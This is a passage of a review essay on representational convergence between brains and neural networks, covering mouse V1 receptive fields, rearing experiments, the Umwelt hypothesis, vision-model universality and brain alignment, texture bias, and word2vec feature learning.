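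In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of V1 neurons, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. On new images, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 after correcting for noise. For each neuron, they used the network to synthesise the image that should excite it most, and then 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of the maximum response. The next day, they showed the mice these images while recording the same neurons.

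The varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, a little less than predicted. Control images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, produced much weaker responses. The variation between a neuron's images therefore shows which changes the neuron tolerates. Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts, one that required a fixed pattern and one that responded to a particular texture however it was shifted. Images built from these two parts produced 86% of the response to the varied images, compared with 31% for images that used a shifting texture throughout.

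In about 77% of neurons, the part that tolerated shifts also preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues then took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different gratings. According to their model, 99% of the neurons preferred an image with a boundary to one with a single grating. 39% preferred a boundary where only spatial frequency changed, 22% preferred one where only orientation changed, and 38% preferred one where both changed. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating instead.

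The match with the network is looser than it appears from these numbers. Ding and colleagues draw the parallel only in their discussion, without measuring how similar the neurons are to the network's units. The two kinds of detector also differ, in that InceptionV1's units combine general fine texture with general coarse texture, while the coarse side of a typical mouse neuron requires one specific pattern. The grating results are the model's predictions, not recordings. The model is itself a convolutional network, so it might favour features that such networks represent easily, although a different model architecture gave similar images and the recordings confirmed that those images work.

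The claims have also become more modest. In the abstract of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, an earlier version of the paper, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) suggested that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract omits this, and the discussion includes only the possibility that the feature is common to both. Ding and colleagues also note the need to test other species, such as monkeys.

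### Changing what kittens see

Rearing experiments come close to changing the data while keeping the learner the same. In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported that kittens raised in a cylinder painted with stripes of one orientation had no cells that preferred the perpendicular orientation.

Later results were less consistent. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) reviews studies that found no cells tuned to the missing orientation, others that found no effect, and several in between. One study imaged large areas of cortex and found that the experienced orientation took up about 60% more area than before. If four orientations had each started with a quarter of the cortex, this growth would give the experienced one 40% and leave 60% for the other three. A group that fitted kittens with goggles found a three-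 to sixfold excess for the experienced orientation. The studies differed in the animals' age, the length of exposure and the method, and some early ones may have sampled too few cells.

Experience also affects how sharply cells are tuned. In kittens with such goggles, cells that preferred the experienced orientation had narrower tuning than normal, and those that preferred other orientations had broader tuning, according to *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals*.

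Hunt and colleagues tested whether sparse coding predicts such changes. They cut 100,000 pairs of patches from stereo photographs, one patch for each eye, and altered them to imitate six kinds of abnormal rearing. For striped rearing, they blurred the images so that mostly one orientation remained. For a covered eye, they removed nearly all the contrast from that eye's patches, and for a squint, they took the two patches from different parts of the scene. They then trained three models on the altered patches: ICA, K-means and a product of experts, a relative of ICA that allows more units than inputs.

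All three models reproduced the main changes seen in cats. The table compares recordings that Hunt and colleagues collected from earlier studies with results from the product of experts model. After normal input, 17% of that model's units responded to only one eye.

| Rearing | Cells in cats | Units in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One eye covered | 1 of 84 responded to the covered eye in an early study | None preferred the covered eye |
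| Eyes covered in turn | 55% and 91% responded to only one eye in two studies | 89% responded to only one eye |
| Horizontal input to one eye, vertical to the other | 25–35% responded to both eyes in one study, against 85% normally | 31% responded to only one eye |
| Squint | About 80% responded to only one eye | 2% responded about equally to both |

The model underestimated the effect of showing each eye a different orientation. The models also differed when one eye was covered most of the time. With just 10% normal input to both eyes, the product of experts and K-means recovered many units for the covered eye, as cats do, but ICA recovered far fewer. ICA had half as many units, so its weaker recovery may be another effect of a resource limit.

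The agreement supports a role for input statistics more than any particular objective. Brito and Gerstner point out that rearing conditions change the inputs that drive learning, and that many learning rules would respond to that change in similar ways. In the models, Gabor-like edge detectors mostly survived altered rearing, with some loss of structure. Rearing affected the detectors' preferred angles and preferred eye more than the kind of feature they were, probably because input limited to stripes or to one eye still contains edges.

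Hunt and colleagues therefore proposed a harsher test, which was to raise animals mainly on sparse noise. Each pixel would vary independently, usually staying near grey but occasionally taking an extreme value. Their models predict tiny receptive fields, mostly without a preferred angle, even if up to half of the input is natural scenes. Gaussian noise should have much less effect. The experiment could also provide evidence about the learning rule, since a rule with a negative selectivity index would instead spread its weights over many such pixels.

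During normal development, the activity that images evoke in ferret V1 becomes less sparse, which seems to contradict the idea that the cortex is learning a sparse code. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that activity in some sparse coding models can also become less sparse as the models learn, so the ferret data do not rule such models out.

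The other test concerns the order in which features appear. In *Modeling Visual Cortical Development*, Ligeralde (2023) found that two sparse coding models trained on images learn coarse features before fine ones. This fits evidence that mouse V1 neurons come to prefer finer stimuli during development. The models learned coarse and fine features at the same rate on artificial data with equal power at all frequencies, so the order came from the images and not from the sparsity objective.

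### Tuning before the eyes open

Many receptive fields have some of their structure before an animal opens its eyes, and much of it also develops in animals raised in the dark. Natural images therefore can't create this early structure in the individual animal. Evolution may have adapted the growth of the visual system to the scenes the animal's ancestors saw, or random connections may provide some tuning from the start, as in Pattadkal and colleagues' model.

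Another reply is that the young visual system generates its own training input. Before vision begins, waves of spontaneous firing spread across the developing retina. Hunt and colleagues cite evidence that these waves statistically resemble natural images in some ways. A learning rule suited to natural images could therefore start by operating on the waves.

To test what a network can learn this way, Ligeralde trained networks on films of real and simulated retinal waves to give similar representations to frames close together in time. Although they had never been trained on natural images, these networks were better than untrained ones at recognising natural images that had been shifted to a different position. They were only slightly better at ordinary classification. Control networks trained on shuffled versions of the films were less effective at separating the shifted images. The experiment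 shows that retinal waves contain useful structure, but it does not show that an animal's orientation tuning comes from them.

If it does, the claim about input statistics can still hold, but "input" would have to mean any activity that reaches the cortex, including activity that does not come from the visible world. Because the retina produces the waves, an animal's genes would influence its training data as well as its architecture. This makes their effects harder to separate in an animal than in a network.

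Later experience still matters despite early structure. Mice need vision to match the preferred angles of their two eyes, and even mature tuning can change quickly. In the adaptation study, one mouse cell initially responded almost equally to every angle but had become sharply tuned to horizontal after twelve minutes of exposure to a grating tilted at 45 degrees.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

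These findings show both agreement and difference, and researchers disagree about which needs explaining. Strong universality is the view that all sufficiently capable systems converge on the same representation of the world, whatever their design, task or type of input. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, treat the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as the main example of this view. They propose instead that a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, which they take to include what the system perceives, what it can act on and what it can use.

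Strong universality assumes that the world has one structure and that the best representation mirrors it, whereas on the Umwelt view, a representation is good if it captures the differences that matter to the system. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is but gains nothing from simulating every particle.

Bosch and colleagues also treat resource limits differently from universalists. Universalists think limited data and capacity keep a system from reaching the optimum, and that this obstacle disappears as the system grows. Bosch and colleagues think energy, speed and body size help determine what the optimum is. For example, seeing the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would require a brain about ten times larger. In their view, a bee with more data and a larger brain would still not develop human representations.

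Universalists attribute agreement between systems to progress towards a common goal, but Bosch and colleagues attribute it to overlapping constraints. They point out that the networks in most comparisons have a very human Umwelt, because people took the photographs, named the categories and based the network designs partly on the brain. Agreement between these networks and human brains may therefore reflect a narrow sample of possible learners.

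The two views also imply different explanations for the differences between systems. If there is only one optimum, any differences between two systems should come from errors particular to each. Bosch and colleagues instead expect many differences to be systematic and useful. For example, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor while humans have three, and image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape.

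Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. A mantis shrimp's photoreceptors give its brain different input from a human's, so this example does not show that the same input would lead to different features. Bosch and colleagues also cite a finding that more closely related species have more similar brain connectivity. They take this as a sign of adaptation, but shared ancestry would produce the same pattern even without adaptation.

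The view they argue against is also more extreme than the one most universalists hold. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument applies only to learners whose observations contain the same information, and those of bees and humans do not. The Umwelt hypothesis also allows some universal representations, such as one of solid obstacles, which an animal can detect by sight, touch or echo. The two sides still disagree about how common such representations are and why they exist. The hypothesis also risks explaining any result, because nearly any two systems share some constraints and differ in others. To make it testable, its proponents have to specify in advance which constraints matter for which features.

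One way to test strong universality against the Umwelt hypothesis would be to train increasingly large networks on the input of another species, such as a bat's echoes or a bee's view of flowers. Strong universality predicts that, as these networks grew, they would become more like networks trained on human photographs. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that they would stop converging while differences remained, and that they would match the bat or the bee better than they match people.

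Another test examines differences from the shared representation. If these are errors, two networks trained separately under the same constraints should differ from it in unrelated ways. If they are adaptations, both networks should differ from it in the same way, and changing the relevant constraint should change that difference. These tests need measures that do not use a mapping flexible enough to hide differences, and images chosen because the systems are likely to respond to them differently. Bosch and colleagues cite networks that predict brain responses to natural scenes well but fail on synthetic images.

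High-low frequency detectors would be good features to test in this way. Finding them in an octopus would favour a cause outside the shared ancestry of mammals, while finding them in macaques would add little, since monkeys and mice are both mammals. To show that the images are the cause, researchers would also have to remove abrupt changes of spatial frequency from a network's training images and check that the detectors no longer form.

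## Object and category features in networks and in the brain

Edge detectors and high-low frequency detectors respond to small parts of an image, while later stages of the visual system respond to whole objects. In primates, many of these later responses occur in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where some groups of neurons prefer faces and others prefer bodies or places. The last layers of networks trained on photographs also group images by the objects in them. Agreement between brains and networks at this level would be stronger evidence that the input determines what a learner represents, because learners could more easily differ here. For example, a photograph of a toy horse resembles both toys and horses, and the pixels do not determine which resemblance matters more.

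*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that nine network architectures all predicted activity in human IT cortex well after training and fitting to the brain data. But trained networks differ in too many ways to show whether the training images are responsible for this agreement, so studies that vary one factor at a time are more informative.

### The same network trained on everyday, satellite and cell images

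In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) changed the training images and kept the learner the same. They trained three copies of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, from scratch. Each copy had 300 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 10 million images. One learned from everyday pictures, such as web photographs and street views, one from satellite photographs, and one from microscope images of cells.

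They then compared the networks with the brain activity of people looking at photographs. Eight people had each viewed up to 10,000 scenes during functional MRI (fMRI), which measures a signal related to blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. For the main measure, the encoding score, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's activity to each voxel's responses, then correlated its predictions with the voxel's responses to new images. Two other scores measure whether the network and the brain process images in the same order. The spatial score is high if early layers best predict regions near V1 and late layers best predict regions farther away. The temporal score is high if early layers best predict the brain's first responses to an image. These responses came from four other people and were recorded through the magnetic fields outside their heads.

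Training raised all three scores regardless of which images the network learned from. Raugel and colleagues conclude that different environments share enough low-level statistics for early visual representations to start forming. This fits the evidence on edge detectors, since satellite photographs and cell images also contain edges. But the copy trained on everyday pictures, the kind of images people see, scored highest on every measure. It had this advantage in all the brain regions studied, including V1, an early visual area, and a region of the prefrontal cortex.

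The reason for this advantage is still unclear. It could come from the colours and textures of everyday scenes, or from meaningful content such as people and furniture. The test may also have favoured the copy trained on everyday images, because the people in the scanner viewed everyday photographs. These were familiar to them and similar to that copy's training images, but unlike those of the other two copies. Raugel and colleagues suggest recording brain responses to other kinds of image to separate these explanations. They also trained only one copy on each kind of image, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

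Model size had a smaller effect. Four versions trained on 1.7 billion everyday images had the following encoding scores, averaged over voxels:

| Parameters | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A roughly fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by about 11%, mostly in higher-level regions rather than V1. A version with 7 billion parameters reached only 0.09 in a separate analysis, so either the trend stops or the two averages are not comparable. The averages are low because they include many voxels that the network predicts poorly. The best voxel scored 0.45. Other evidence on size is mixed too. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews one study in which more accurate networks matched the brain better up to a plateau, and another in which more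 complex networks matched it worse.

The 7-billion-parameter version also showed when the agreement forms. Its encoding score started at 0.03 and reached half of its final value after about 2% of training, or 800 million images. Activity in V1 became predictable early in training, while activity in the prefrontal cortex became predictable late. Across regions, the time this took correlated with distance from V1 (0.91) and with how much a region expands between infancy and adulthood. Raugel and colleagues see the correlation with expansion as a possible parallel with human development. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because many properties of the cortex change gradually from back to front, and any of them would correlate with the order in which the network learned.

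Networks can also have similar encoding scores even when their intermediate layers are organised very differently. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found this in networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data. The layers of CLIP, an image-text model, followed the order of the brain's visual areas, but those of networks trained to classify images or divide them into regions did not. Many of the models also lost this correspondence at larger sizes, whereas larger DINOv3 models tended to have higher spatial and temporal scores.

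Other comparisons of training images also support the idea that the data matter, but less cleanly. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, built ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images. They chose its 565 categories by how often people use their names and how concrete those names are. Networks trained on ecoset were better models of human higher-level visual cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) compared two architectures trained on four collections. Networks trained on ImageNet, which has about a million images, predicted neurons better than networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, so the number of images cannot matter most. In both studies, however, changing the images also changed the labels or captions, and therefore the objective.

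### The dimensions that networks share

The opposite test keeps the kind of images the same and varies the learner. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) applied it to more than 200,000 dimensions of network activity. Each dimension is a principal component of one layer's activity and has a value for each image. They gave each dimension two scores. Universality is the median correlation between the dimension's values and predictions from the activity of other networks. Brain similarity is the average correlation between its values and predictions from the fMRI responses of eight people to 872 images.

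The study covered 20 copies of one network that started from different random weights, 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and nine networks of one design trained on different tasks, such as recognising objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. In all three groups, most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A small number had high universality, and these also had the highest brain similarity. The rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was between 0.61 and 0.68.

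Part of this correlation arises because the strongest components of a network's activity tend to be both universal and similar to the brain. After Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. When they reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and repeated a standard representational similarity analysis, the match with the visual cortex hardly changed, and on average improved slightly.

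Some shared dimensions concern what an image shows. In the last hidden layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. Similarities between images computed from these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities between the images' captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

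Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, because natural images produce some of the same patterns in any stack of random convolutional filters. But these dimensions mostly represented coarse changes in brightness, and their similarity to the brain was much lower. Image statistics and a convolutional architecture are therefore enough to give networks some common dimensions, but the dimensions they share with people require learning.

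The trained networks within each group had mostly learned from the same images. To test whether this mattered, Chen and Bonner compared networks that had the same architecture and objective but were trained on different kinds of images (objects, complex scenes, faces or places). These networks still shared some dimensions, which were again the ones most similar to the brain. Chen and Bonner describe this analysis as preliminary.

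### Scoring universality across 162 networks

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 162 models to test which design choices make a dimension common. They showed each model 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer. They then converted the distance between each pair of photographs in that layer into a similarity between 0 and 1.

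They then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a value of zero or more, called a loading, on every dimension. The similarity of two photographs is the sum of the products of their loadings on each dimension. If a dog photograph has loadings of 0.8 on an animal dimension and 0.2 on an outdoor dimension, and a cat photograph has 0.9 and 0.1, their similarity is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A car with loadings of 0 and 0.5 has a similarity of only 0.10 to the dog. Because loadings can't be negative, the dimensions can't cancel each other, which makes them easier to interpret.

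To score a dimension, Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of its model one-to-one with those of another model, choosing the pairing with the best total match. The match between two lists of loadings w and v is

(w·v)² / (|w|²|v|²),

which is 1 if one list is a multiple of the other. For example, the lists (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) have a match of 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. The universality of a dimension is its average match across the other 161 models, calibrated against shuffled photographs because even unrelated lists of positive numbers overlap.

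The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The ceiling, estimated from repeated runs on the same model, had a median of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of what the method could realistically detect.

People recruited online then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by the kind of object or concept, sometimes along with visual appearance. But universal dimensions contributed no more than the others to a model's overall table of similarities. This helps to reconcile the result with *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), which found that visual properties dominate the dimensions of networks. Networks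 can share conceptual dimensions even if much of what each network represents is visual or hard to interpret.

The average universality of a model's dimensions correlated with how well the model predicted activity in the IT cortex of two macaques (r = 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (r = 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of these choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. So although the correlations across models are strong, even the more universal dimensions failed to predict most individual choices.

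### Effects of architecture and task

Mahner and colleagues compared 64 models trained on the same ImageNet classification task: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers and nine of other designs. Architecture had no significant effect on universality (p = 0.33 after correction for multiple tests). It explained an estimated 7% of the variance, but the confidence interval extended to 29%, so a moderate effect is still possible. Neither the number of parameters nor accuracy on ImageNet was correlated with universality.

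The Taskonomy networks share one architecture and one set of images, but each learned a different visual task. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. Those trained on three-dimensional structure came next, followed by those trained on other geometric properties and on two-dimensional tasks. Differences between these four groups explained about 60% of the variance in universality. Denoising, in which a network removes random noise from an image, had the lowest score. The same images can therefore lead to more or less universal dimensions depending on the training task, just as in Hermann and Lampinen's networks, where training strengthened whichever property the task required.

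Other comparisons of objectives were inconclusive. Networks that learned to tell images apart had more universal dimensions than networks trained on tasks such as jigsaw puzzles, but the difference was not significant after correction. A comparison of training with and without language used only nine models. Mahner and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but several comparisons were too small to rule out large effects.

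The results on architecture fit earlier work. Most of the 162 models came from *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), which Mahner and colleagues cite among studies in which the training data and objective often mattered more than architecture for similarity to brains and behaviour. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that transformers matched people better than convolutional networks did, but not among recent models. It could not separate the effect of the objective from that of the amount of data, because the two were strongly correlated in the available networks.

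A network can learn category features even when its training objective doesn't involve categories. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework*, trained a network to distinguish individual images without labels. The network's representations of similar-looking images ended up close together, and because members of a category tend to look alike, some category structure appeared. This is good evidence that the images contribute to category features. Konkle and Alvarez also cite work showing that networks trained with some other label-free objectives match the brain less well than networks trained with labels, so the objective matters too.

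### Why the studies seem to disagree about training images

Raugel and colleagues found that the type of training image matters, while Mahner and colleagues reported that neither the size nor the choice of the dataset changed universality substantially. Most of the disagreement comes from how different the images were. Raugel and colleagues compared photographs, satellite images and pictures of cells, which show very different things. Mahner and colleagues compared two versions of ImageNet, one much larger than the other, and separately compared seven CLIP models of the same design, trained on different collections of captioned images from the web. Such collections contain much the same things, so swapping one for another changes the input statistics relatively little.

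The universality scores of the seven CLIP models varied less than those of most random groups of seven models. But models in the random groups differed in architecture and objective as well as images, so the comparison shows that models with the same design and similar images score alike, but doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

Mahner and colleagues made one comparison with a larger contrast, using four of Konkle and Alvarez's networks that differed only in their training data. The network trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for the networks trained on varied objects. Limiting the images to faces cut universality almost in half, a change in the same direction as Raugel and colleagues' result. This is also consistent with Chen and Bonner's preliminary test, because networks can share a few strong dimensions even if their average agreement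 is low.

The Taskonomy networks may be another example. Even the group trained on object and scene classification had a mean universality of about 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to narrow training tasks, but a narrow set of images could also lower them.

Raugel and colleagues measured similarity to human brains, while Mahner and colleagues measured similarity to other networks. A change in training images could affect one more than the other, although the two usually rise together. Together, the results suggest that ordinary web photographs favour certain object features and that it matters little which large collection of them a network learns from, but not that any set of natural images would lead to the same features.

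### Agreement between one person's brain and another's

Comparing people with one another shows how much agreement to expect from very similar learners. Researchers usually align two people's brain responses by showing them the same images, but *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) aligned the fMRI responses of eight people who had each seen different images.

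For each person, the researchers trained an encoder, a program that turned fMRI responses into shorter lists of numbers that changed as little as possible when the same image was repeated. They sorted each person's lists into clusters, then matched clusters between people using only the similarities among each person's clusters. For example, if one person had two clusters close together and a third far away, they looked for the same arrangement in the other person's clusters. They used these matches to estimate the rotation between the two people's lists, then improved the estimate with further rounds of matching. They then adjusted the rotations between pairs of people so that the lists from all eight people fitted into one shared space.

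The test used 515 images that all participants had seen but that were left out of training. Given one person's response to an image, the method found the same image among another person's responses 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. The correct image had an average rank of 2.1, compared with 258 for random guessing. This test is also stricter than encoding scores because it allows only rotations, while encoding scores use flexible linear maps.

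Networks did worse when Marcos-Manchón and colleagues fitted maps from four of them to the brain responses, this time using matching images. The best network found the correct image 29% of the time with a map close to a rotation, and the best result with a more flexible linear map was 51%. The networks therefore contain much of the information in the brain responses but arrange it differently.

However, the comparison favours the brains because each person's responses had passed through the same kind of encoder, which may have made them more alike. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated this effect from real agreement between brains. They also point out that finding the right image does not prove that all distances match; the average correlation between people's tables of distances was 0.63. The result also cannot show that images cause the agreement, since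 people share genes, a body plan and many experiences besides what they see.

### Texture bias

The best-known evidence against human-like object features in networks is a 2018 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which found that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. The study used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly choose the shape category. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture category on 70 to 80% of trials.

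Texture and shape usually indicate the same category in photographs, so the images alone don't force a network to use one rather than the other. The same was true of Hermann and Lampinen's pictures when two properties always occurred together.

Recent work has cast doubt on the original measure of texture bias but still finds the bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) tested whether people agree on what cue-conflict images show, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, so many of the textures were ambiguous even to people. A new set of clearer images raised agreement to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. Convolutional networks still identified more of the textures (63%) than the shapes (46%) in these images.

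The score can also change for reasons unrelated to how well a network represents shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the background texture from the test images, without changing the objects' shapes, made networks appear more sensitive to shape. It raised the score as much as training networks on images with altered textures did, and researchers had taken the gain from that training as evidence of better shape features.

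Texture bias also depends on the training objective. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks trained with language guidance relied much more on shape than standard ones did. But *BareBones* (2026) tested modern vision-language models on images with all colour and texture removed, and described a "texture bias cliff" in their performance. Texture bias therefore persists even in models trained with language, and its strength depends on the test as well as the network.

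### Metamers and other mismatches

Researchers use model metamers to test which differences between inputs a network ignores. A metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity in one layer of the network as a natural input does. Researchers make one by adjusting noise until the activity matches. If the network ignores the same differences as people do, the metamer should still look to people like the original object.

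In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues found that people usually could not recognise metamers made from late layers. Other networks often could not recognise them either, so many of the differences that a network ignores are particular to that network. People recognised metamers more easily when they came from networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. These results concern the networks of that period, but high encoding scores in newer models do not show that the mismatch has gone, because those scores usually come from natural photographs, which do not include metamers.

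Older comparisons also found differences within natural images. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (2021) reports that object representations in the human visual system become more independent of changes, such as different viewing conditions, from lower to higher areas. In 14 convolutional networks, they became less independent from lower to higher layers. People also tend to see objects shaped like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug, as animal-like. According to *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, no tested network had this bias, even after the researchers added properties of human vision such as feedback connections or sensitivity to global shape. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from the importance of animal-like objects in people's past experience. That importance depends on what an animal has to do and avoid,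 as well as on how often it sees something.

### Networks built for human purposes

People built nearly all the networks in these comparisons for tasks that people care about, so Bosch and colleagues' point about the human Umwelt of such networks applies here too. At least 64 of Mahner and colleagues' 162 models learned to sort ImageNet photographs into categories, and many others learned from captions. Even networks trained without labels learn from photographs that usually have an object near the centre, and engineers tend to keep label-free methods that are useful for recognising objects. The test images add to the problem, since Mahner and colleagues used photographs of everyday objects.

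This selection affects universality scores, because a score depends on which other networks are in the comparison. Suppose a collection has 80 networks trained to recognise objects and 20 trained to estimate depth. One dimension occurs in all the object networks and only those, and another occurs in all the depth networks and only those. If matches count as 1 and non-matches as 0, the object dimension scores 79/99, or 0.80, and the depth dimension scores 19/99, or 0.19. With 80 depth networks and 20 object networks, the scores would be reversed. Chen and Bonner give a more extreme example. If researchers trained every network to count red pixels, that feature would be universal, even though it would be useless for most purposes and have little in common with the brain.

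The Taskonomy result could have the same explanation. Networks trained to classify objects may have had the most universal dimensions because so many of the other models had also learned to do so. Mahner and colleagues found that the ranking of the scores mostly stayed the same when they left out whole families of models, with a correlation of 0.83. But leaving out one family does not rule out this explanation if the remaining families have similar purposes.

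Selection by engineers can't easily explain the match with macaque IT cortex, because engineers didn't design monkey brains. If object dimensions were common only because of human labels, they would be less likely to predict the activity of monkey neurons. But monkeys and people are both primates that find food, recognise faces and handle objects, so the match could reflect shared needs as well as shared image statistics. Bosch and colleagues expect this under the Umwelt hypothesis.

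Mahner and colleagues also tested nine models that had been trained further to match human similarity judgments, and universality rose in eight of them. They take this to suggest that universal dimensions capture something that biological vision also captures. It could equally mean that the other models in the comparison are already biased towards human concepts, so making a network more human-like also makes it more similar to them. Deciding between these explanations would require networks trained on tasks that were not chosen for their usefulness to people, tested on images with little human relevance. Mahner and colleagues describe using such images as an important next step.

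## What text statistics fix in language models

Human purposes shape vision networks through the choice of photographs and tasks, but they shape language models through the data itself, because people wrote the text. A photograph of a party doesn't mark who is a guest and who is an intruder, but people write about the two differently, and a model can learn the distinction from their sentences. Models learn most value-relevant concepts, such as harm, consent and honesty, in this way.

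Two language models that share a human concept could both have picked it up from people who already had it, rather than discovering it independently. Agreement between language models is therefore weak evidence that reality has one best description. For the practical question of whether machines will share human concepts, though, a copied concept could be as useful as an independently discovered one.

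### Features from counting words

A word-embedding model gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, which it learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The best-known example, word2vec, raises the inner product of two words' vectors when the words occur together and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) simplifies word2vec's objective enough to solve it.

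Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and Pᵢ the overall probability of word i. If words occurred independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The simplified model learns the relative deviation from independence,

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

Apart from constants, its objective is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)² over all pairs of words, where wᵢ is the vector of word i. Training therefore factorizes the matrix M by finding vectors whose inner products match its entries as closely as possible.

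As a toy example, suppose a corpus has four words and 48 nearby pairs:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| queen | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| man | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| woman | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Each row sums to 12, so each word has probability 1/4, and if the words were independent, every cell would contain 48/16 = 3 pairs. M is then 0.5 where the count is 5, 0 where it is 3, and −1 where it is 1. Two eigenvectors of M have eigenvalue 1.5. One is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates royal words from common ones, and the other is (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates male words from female ones. The remaining two have eigenvalue −0.5.

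A model with two numbers per word keeps the two strongest patterns. It gives king the vector (0.61, 0.61), queen (0.61, −0.61), man (−0.61, 0.61) and woman (−0.61, −0.61). The inner products are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, the closest two numbers per word can get to 0.5, 0 and −1. The model received no labels for which words were royal or female, yet it has a feature for each property. It also completes an analogy, because king − man + woman gives (0.61, −0.61), the vector for queen.

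The counts don't determine the orientation of the vectors, because the objective contains only inner products, which stay the same when all the vectors rotate together. After a rotation by 45 degrees, king can be (0.87, 0), and neither number represents rank or sex alone. Principal components can't recover the rank and sex axes here because the eigenvalues are equal. They would recover them if rank affected the counts more than sex did.

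Resource limits and training time determine how many patterns a model learns. Starting from small random vectors, it learns a pattern with eigenvalue λ in about (1/λ)·ln(λ/s²) units of time, where s² is their initial variance. With s² = 0.0001, that is 5.0 units for λ = 2 and 9.2 for λ = 1. In this theory, a small or briefly trained model learns only some of the features that a larger or longer-trained model learns.

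Karkada and colleagues trained both the simplified model and word2vec on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. In both, the top three components corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. The words closest to the hundredth component had no obvious theme.

Even in this simple setting, the same counts and the same number of dimensions can give good or poor features, depending on how the objective weights errors. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would learn log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) if its vectors were long enough. This is the same log ratio as in Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence. But 200 numbers per word are too few to reproduce the whole table. The best least-squares fit to the log ratios solved only 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 66.3% for a fit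 to M and 68.0% for word2vec. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity for words that hardly ever occur together, so the fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs.

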